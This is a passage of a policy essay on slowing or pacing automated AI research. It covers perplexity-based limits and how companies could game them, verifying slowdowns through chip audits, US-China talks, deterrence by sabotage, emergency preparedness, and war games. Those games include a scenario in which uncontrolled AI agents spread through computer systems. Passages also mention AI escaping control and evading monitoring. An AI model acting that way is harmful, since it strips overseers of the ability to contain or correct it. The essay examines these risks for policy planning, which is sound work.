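First, perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). The best scores have risen by about 14 points a year, so that gap equals more than a year and a half of progress. GPT-4.5 even had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026), so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

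OpenAI's graph supports this objection. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although they are almost three years apart. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made in that time. But perplexity has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit set now would restrain more than one set in 2023.

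The second objection is that a company could make its score worse without making its model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model could be extremely capable but never write the letter Z. Because it gives Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. Auditors would spot that trick, but they would have to read the company's training data and algorithms to catch subtler ones.

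Scores can also differ without any cheating. Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which Davidmanheim says makes their perplexity per token lower. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of one quarter. The one that treats the word as a single token has a perplexity of 4, while the one that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a perplexity of 2. A fairly easy solution is to measure the loss per character on a shared set of texts.

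Kaplan's third objection is that if governments or companies limited only the main training, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

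Larsen and colleagues accept much of this but still support a perplexity limit. They think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, so a lasting slowdown would need other limits too. But they argue that the industry currently has no standard, and that a weak first one could be improved. This is a reasonable case for using perplexity as one limit among several, though it would be a poor limit on its own. It also wouldn't cover efficiency gains, which matter for a fast takeoff. If a company made a model ten times cheaper to run, the model's perplexity would stay the same while the company's automated workforce grew tenfold.

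Kaplan would also track overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is closest to the feedback loop, and companies have found it the hardest to measure.

### Getting rivals to slow down together

Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be difficult. The general idea has wide support. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. When Dario Amodei called for resident evaluators in September, he also proposed capability limits with compulsory checkpoints, and possibly limits on training compute and the speed of AI-driven research. Altman and Elon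 Musk promptly agreed.

No AI developer has stopped for long, because each would need to know that the others had stopped too. In June 2026, Anthropic called for an option to slow down that all sides could verify.

Large training runs are among the easier things to check because they need many advanced chips in buildings that use a great deal of power, and the chips come from a very specific supply chain. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* regards this as a significant source of leverage. Inside a data centre, auditors could compare a company's records with what its chips were doing. Devices attached to the network could help show whether the chips were serving customers or training a model, and cryptographic proofs could confirm some claims without revealing the company's code. AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors would be enough within one country. Between countries,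 a government might tamper with the equipment, so inspectors would need sturdier hardware checks that engineers have not yet developed.

Verification would miss algorithmic improvements that researchers make on paper or in small tests, because inspectors of large data centres would not see them. It could also miss disguised work, such as when an outside "customer" pays for a model's output and returns it as training data.

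Hidden chips would matter more as software improved. Suppose an agreement covered 95% of the world's AI chips and algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year. To do the work that all the chips could do at the start, the hidden 5% would need a twentyfold gain in efficiency:

ln 20 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.7 years

A fixed limit on computing would therefore become ineffective in under three years, or much sooner if automated research continued in secret. A slowdown would last longer if it also held back algorithmic progress, but algorithmic progress is the hardest part for inspectors to detect.

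### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have started to talk about AI. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the United States had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control. The US treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that people must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

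An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding during a takeoff. An agreement on the pace of research would require much more, including definitions, inspectors and a way to deal with cheating.

The United States could slow down first and hope that China followed. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese developers learn from American models and algorithms, and would have less to copy after a halt. By this estimate, the United States could slow down alone for about a year at most, whereas an international agreement might last for years or decades. The one-year figure is a guess, and it would be too long if Chinese companies had already automated more of their research than outsiders realised.

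Better security could lengthen the US lead. At present a foreign government could probably steal an advanced model soon after a US company built it, so racing ahead may do little to preserve that lead. If the United States slowed development and quickly improved its protection of models from theft, it might be further ahead by the time AI became superhuman.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

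If governments can't agree, they might restrain each other with threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that feared a rival was about to gain overwhelming power from AI could sabotage the rival's project, at first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and in the extreme with physical attacks on data centres. If every major power knew this, they argued, none would try for sole control of superintelligence. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the cold war doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

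This approach is attractive because it requires no trust. Data centres are large and hard to hide, and states can threaten to attack them without a treaty. The 
threat could also give governments a reason to accept inspections, since a state that shows its rivals what it is doing is less likely to be attacked because of a misunderstanding.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the idea in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack that everyone would notice, whereas sabotage would have to come before the feared event, based on an estimate of how close a rival was to it. A software intelligence explosion makes that estimate especially hard, because the decisive changes happen in code inside one company. Even a regulator that received quarterly reports might have less than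 four months' notice, and a foreign intelligence service would probably have less.

Sabotage might also fail. Wrecking a data centre does not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere, or the methods that its developers know. A state that doubted whether a late attack would work would have reason to attack early, perhaps in response to a false alarm. An attack on another nuclear power's territory could also start a war. The threat of sabotage may still make governments hesitate before a reckless race, but sabotage is a far more dangerous way to slow research at a chosen moment than a halt that both sides can check.

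### The case against slowing

The most direct drawback of a slowdown is that the benefits of better AI arrive later. The length of the delay depends on which activities are restricted. Allowing only older models to be used for AI research would still let customers use the newest ones, and capping the computing power used for research would leave more for serving customers. But both measures would delay the better systems that the research would have produced.

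Slowing could also protect the companies that are already ahead. 罗 points out that the leading companies were the ones that called for a slowdown, and argues that a warning about risk is credible only if the resulting rules treat everyone alike. A limit at the current frontier would stop the leaders first, but it would also prevent others from overtaking them. Some limits are easier for a government to abuse than others. A cap on the share of computing spent on research applies equally to every company, and auditors can show whether a company broke it. A risk estimate depends on judgment, so an official could use it to hold back one company or excuse another.

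A slowdown could also lead to a rebound. If a limit stops companies from training better models but researchers keep finding better methods, unused improvements accumulate. When the limit ends, or somebody breaks it, a company could apply them all at once, causing a sudden jump in progress that might otherwise have been smooth. Larsen and colleagues think this makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained beforehand. Governments could reduce the rebound by lifting the limit in stages or by also restricting research into better algorithms, though research restrictions would be much more intrusive and harder to enforce.

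Even supporters of strict limits disagree about when they should begin. The members of AI Futures Project agree that they should start by roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some of them would start now, while others think doing so would bring little or no benefit. Starting early uses up some of the time a country can lose before its rivals catch up. Waiting risks letting AI go well beyond the agreed point while officials are still arguing about whether it has got there.

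## What should be prepared in advance?

In a fast takeoff, a government could probably use only the measures it had already authorised, staffed and rehearsed. Agreeing when to limit AI research would achieve little if officials then had to draft a law, hire inspectors and work out who could give the order. In the accelerating case from earlier, a regulator that receives quarterly reports has less than four months left when efficiency first more than doubles in a quarter, and legislatures rarely pass contested laws that quickly.

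Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures now and activate them as evidence arrives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares technology advancing ten times as fast, while people think at their usual speed, to technology advancing normally while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Parliaments and courts would also keep their usual schedules.

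Some preparations take a long time, however urgent they are. According to Lawfare, a few weeks' notice might have been enough for defenders when Claude Mythos Preview showed how good AI had become at hacking. Vaccines, stockpiles and sturdier infrastructure take much longer. Some decisions are hard to reverse, such as releasing an open model or letting advanced chips leave the country. Agreements to share power also have to come early, because a company or state that already had a decisive lead would have little reason to sign one.

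### Plans for incidents and plans for acceleration

Most emergency planning for AI starts with a system that has already done something dangerous. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare ways to contain a system quickly. Gruetzemacher (2026) plans for the period after people have lost control, when they would need to contain the system, neutralise the threat and keep essential institutions working.

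Both plans would help if AI agents escaped during a takeoff, but they would do little if one company's research ran at twelve times its normal pace while every AI system behaved as intended.

China has added AI to its national emergency planning. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025), the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: preparing, watching for warning signs, responding and rebuilding. A national standards committee has since applied these phases to generative AI.

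Zhang and colleagues point out that China's AI rules mostly target harmful content and security problems. They propose requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities at set intervals and to strengthen safeguards at thresholds fixed in advance. These thresholds are based on what a system can do, not how fast it is improving, so in a fast takeoff a system could pass several between two scheduled tests.

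*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes broader proposals for the United States. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would become the lead agency for AI risks, and a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council would coordinate the other agencies. Officials would write contingency plans so that policy could change quickly, and a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary arrangements failed. The contingency plans could cover a fast takeoff, but the report's main examples are cyberattacks, biological weapons and malfunctioning AI.

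The Institute for Progress (IFP) and Chan and colleagues plan for acceleration itself. IFP proposes an "if-then" approach, in which the government specifies in advance which kinds of automated research would be dangerous, and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, incentives would encourage it to move chips and staff towards serving customers, making automated research safer or protecting society. Under this approach, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. People who disagree about takeoff might still accept such a rule, since those who think no company will reach the threshold would expect it to impose no burden. IFP leaves the thresholds to later analysis. It also wants the White House to give each agency a clear role.

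Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress, including ones that disrupt the labour market or relations between states. They also recommend that governments work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research workloads.

### A risk council and a task force

Someone in government would have to notice the evidence and act on it. Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025, proposed a standing AI risks council in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026). Technical leaders from AI companies would meet intelligence and security officials every week to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including foreign ones. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what the government should do if it were true.

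Each meeting would produce a classified assessment for one senior White House official, who could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly argues that this needs no new agency or law. She models it on a CISA programme that got competing technology companies to share information about cyber threats. She calls that programme imperfect and says it lacked a regular schedule and a decision-maker who had to respond.

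A weekly meeting would suit a fast takeoff much better than a quarterly report. But Easterly designed the council around incidents and capabilities, so it would need to add measures of research speed. The company representatives would also be helping to judge their own companies and their rivals, which is a reason to give the final decision to an official.

The US government has since set up a less frequent and less precisely defined arrangement. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

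Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". One of its leaders is building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

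So far this is mainly preparation for incidents. A company whose research sped up dramatically without a breach might have nothing to report. The advisers could include automated research under "model control", but the published description doesn't require them to. The task force also oversees an accord that AI chief executives signed in September. Trump has called it "morally binding", but a moral commitment would not give inspectors the right to enter a laboratory.

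The 120-day timetable is a reason to start early. The fourth quarterly report would come about four months before the ninth doubling, so a task force formed in response to it and working to the same timetable would finish too late.

### A plan in four stages

The published proposals fit into a plan with stages much like China's four phases, but they leave gaps. Entries marked "inferred" in the table come from reasoning about those gaps, and no published proposal makes that exact choice. The institutions are American because most of the proposals are.

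| Stage | Who decides | Evidence | Main measures | Legal power | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising automation | Egan and colleagues: CAISI leads on AI risks | Chan and colleagues: standard company reports on automation and pace | Chan and colleagues: emergency plans and war games | IFP: a transparency law | Inferred: no end date, but a review every six months |
| Suspected onset | Oman Observer: one accountable White House official | Inferred: an indicator reaches its trigger | Oman Observer: more government testing. Inferred: inspection of company records | Inferred: a right of inspection, enacted beforehand | Inferred: lapses after 30 days unless inspectors confirm the acceleration |
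| Confirmed acceleration | Inferred: the president, with Congress voting on any extension | Inferred: inspectors' findings agree with the indicator | Chan and colleagues: a pause in specific research workloads. IFP: chips and staff move to safer uses | Inferred: a pause law, enacted beforehand, with the same threshold for every company | Chan and colleagues: adequate safeguards. Inferred: expiry after 90 days without a vote |
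| Aftermath | Egan and colleagues: a body that reviews what happened | Inferred: logs that companies have kept since the first stage | Zhang and colleagues: recovery and reconstruction | Inferred: power to demand records and testimony | Inferred: published findings, then a vote to keep or repeal each power |

The stages become more expensive as the evidence improves, because early alarms would often be wrong. In the earlier example, where inspectors check a yearly alarm, the alarm would start the second stage in about 40% of years. Inspectors would confirm an acceleration in about 5% of years, and a third of those confirmations would be mistaken. An inspection every few years is tolerable, but a mistaken pause would be expensive, so any pause should expire unless elected politicians decide to continue it.

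The plan could still work in time if the legal power to order a pause already existed. Suppose that in the accelerating case, monthly reports reveal the doubling in month 10.5, inspectors take a month to confirm it, and the pause takes effect two weeks later. By then, in month 12, software efficiency would have risen about 13-fold. Without a pause, it would reach 512-fold, the ninth doubling, about five months later. If the pause needed a new law that took six months to pass after the inspection, it would take effect after the ninth doubling.

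The largest gap is in legal power. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, but such controls are poorly suited to research that never leaves a company. In August, after the hack of Hugging Face, Representative Ted Lieu called for an AI "kill switch" in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from his office. A shutdown law written for escaped models might not apply to a company whose models had not escaped, so legislators should specify in any such law whether the speed of research is sufficient grounds for a shutdown.

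### What war games can show

A war game is a cheap way to test a plan. Chan and colleagues recommend games that simulate an intelligence explosion, and cite three examples: AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise based on its fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, a cyber scenario from RAND's "Infinite Potential" series, and Intelligence Rising. In Intelligence Rising and the *AI 2027* exercise, players act as governments and AI companies and make decisions in turns as AI advances.

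The RAND exercises are shorter and begin with a crisis. Ten to sixteen people play members of the US National Security Council or a similar group for two hours, with no preparation. A facilitator presents a scenario in two turns, and the players advise the president on how to respond.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, a massive cyberattack hits the United States, and nobody knows who is responsible. About a week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents caused it and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. The players wanted very different responses, some of them incompatible, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system. Whoever was to blame, they wanted secure communications, backup systems and a detailed plan, written beforehand,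 for finding and shutting down compromised machines. They thought the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out.

The scenario closest to a takeoff is Two Moonshots. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran it six times for *Infinite Potential*. Players first hear that China has started a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. Then a US company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to general intelligence, and asks for government support.

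The players struggled to judge whether the technical claims were true. Those who thought the first country to develop advanced AI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the US lead for an understanding with China. The choice therefore depended heavily on how long an advantage would last. The players had no way to answer that question during the game, but a government could at least study it beforehand.

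Other exercises have reached more officials. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (*Infinite Potential*, 2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants, about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026) had 15 to 20 senior officials play cabinet ministers in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises on loss of control, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say exposed a gap in knowledge about the consequences.

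These games cannot predict what would happen in a real crisis. Four runs with up to 16 players each could involve 64 people, but players in the same room influence one another, so there are only four independent results. Even if only half of all possible groups would choose an option, there is a 6% chance that all four groups would choose it. The designers also decide what the players learn and when. A game that opens with a Chinese crash programme will produce a discussion about competition. RAND says it needs more runs before it can judge which policies are best.

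A single run of a game can still expose a real practical gap, such as nobody at the table having the authority to order an inspection, even if the story is unlikely. It is harder to establish whether anyone then fixes the gap, because RAND's reports record what players wanted, not whether a government provided it. RAND published the Robot Insurgency players' wish for a response plan in 2025, and in October 2026 the US task force was still commissioning a report on the risks.

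### Preparations that help at any speed

Many useful preparations don't depend on a correct forecast of takeoff. Vaccine factories, protective equipment and disease monitoring would help against any pandemic, natural or engineered. Backup systems for water and power would limit the damage from human hackers, storms and AI agents. IFP would give the cyber work to CISA, CAISI, the National Security Agency and the national cyber director, and the biological work to Congress, the White House science office and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

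Resilience may also be a competitive advantage. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries should judge their success with AI by what remains after accidents, misuse and disruption. As an invented example, suppose one country gains $1 trillion a year from AI but loses 40% of it to such problems. Another gains the same amount but starts two years later and loses only 10%. The second country catches up after six years:

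6 × $0.6 trillion = 4 × $0.9 trillion = $3.6 trillion

The argument is strongest in the many futures where AI causes frequent damage but no single catastrophe. It is weaker for a fast takeoff, in which a lead of two years, or even two months, might decide who holds power before the slower country can catch up.

Jackson also lists job losses among the harms, and warns that severe losses could cause a violent backlash. A government could prepare by making support automatic. In the United States, the Extended Benefits programme lengthens unemployment payments when a state's unemployment rises far enough. A similar trigger could expand income support or retraining after an AI shock without waiting for a new law. Since unemployment would probably rise well after AI research had accelerated, the trigger would cushion the effects but provide no early warning.

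Public bodies will also need their own AI tools to keep up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building and testing tools for forecasting, negotiation and policy advice before an explosion, and removing rules that make them needlessly hard for governments to use. Buying such tools is difficult even in normal times. Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, found that emergency managers choose among many AI products with limited time, technical skill and standardised information about how well the products work. Regulators should also have tools from more than one supplier, so that they don't have to rely on a company's AI to assess that same company.

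The same tools could make a government dangerously powerful. Officials can refuse an unlawful order, but an AI system that did their work might obey it. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI to follow the law and publishing the specifications for how it should behave. Legislatures and courts could have AI tools to check the executive, and citizens' groups could have timely access to systems that help them detect and challenge abuses. These safeguards can take years to establish, and a government already benefiting from their absence would have little reason to add them.

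### Abuse, stale plans and racing

Emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. Under US law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents were still renewing the 1979 emergency over Iran more than forty years later. A pause power could also do damage if a government used it to protect a favoured company. The staged plan therefore gives Congress, not the president, the vote on extending a pause. Common thresholds and court review would also help, though none of these protections is certain to stop a government determined to ignore them.

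A government without a plan can still abuse its powers. After Mythos Preview, some US officials floated highly restrictive licensing, which Lawfare cites as an example of how quickly an unprepared government can overreach. IFP fears that a frightened public would demand crude measures such as a ban on new data centres. If it is truly narrow, a power that legislators debate in calm conditions is probably safer than a broad one that officials improvise during a crisis.

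Plans also go out of date. If AI advanced at twelve times its normal pace, a plan last revised six months earlier would be behind by six years' worth of normal progress. Anthropic has already had to redefine its threshold for automated research twice in six months. The parts of a plan most likely to remain useful are those that depend least on the technology, such as who can order an inspection, how to reach a company's head of security at night, and when a power expires. Technical thresholds need frequent revision, and a plan could name the people responsible for revising them.

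The third objection, that preparation can encourage a race, is the hardest to answer. Officials learn from exercises and emergency plans that AI may soon decide the balance of power, and Two Moonshots suggests that some would respond by trying to reach that point first. A rival could also mistake preparations to take control of data centres for preparations to win the race. IFP recommends both tighter chip controls to extend the US lead and joint guidelines with China on rapid AI progress, but China may be less willing to cooperate on guidelines while the United States is tightening controls.

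Some measures are more likely than others to provoke a race. A vaccine stockpile threatens nobody, but a secret plan to give one company all the country's chips would alarm any rival that discovered it. Egan and colleagues recommend discussing incident response with adversaries as well as allies. Governments could go further and show each other the parts of their plans that would restrain their own companies.
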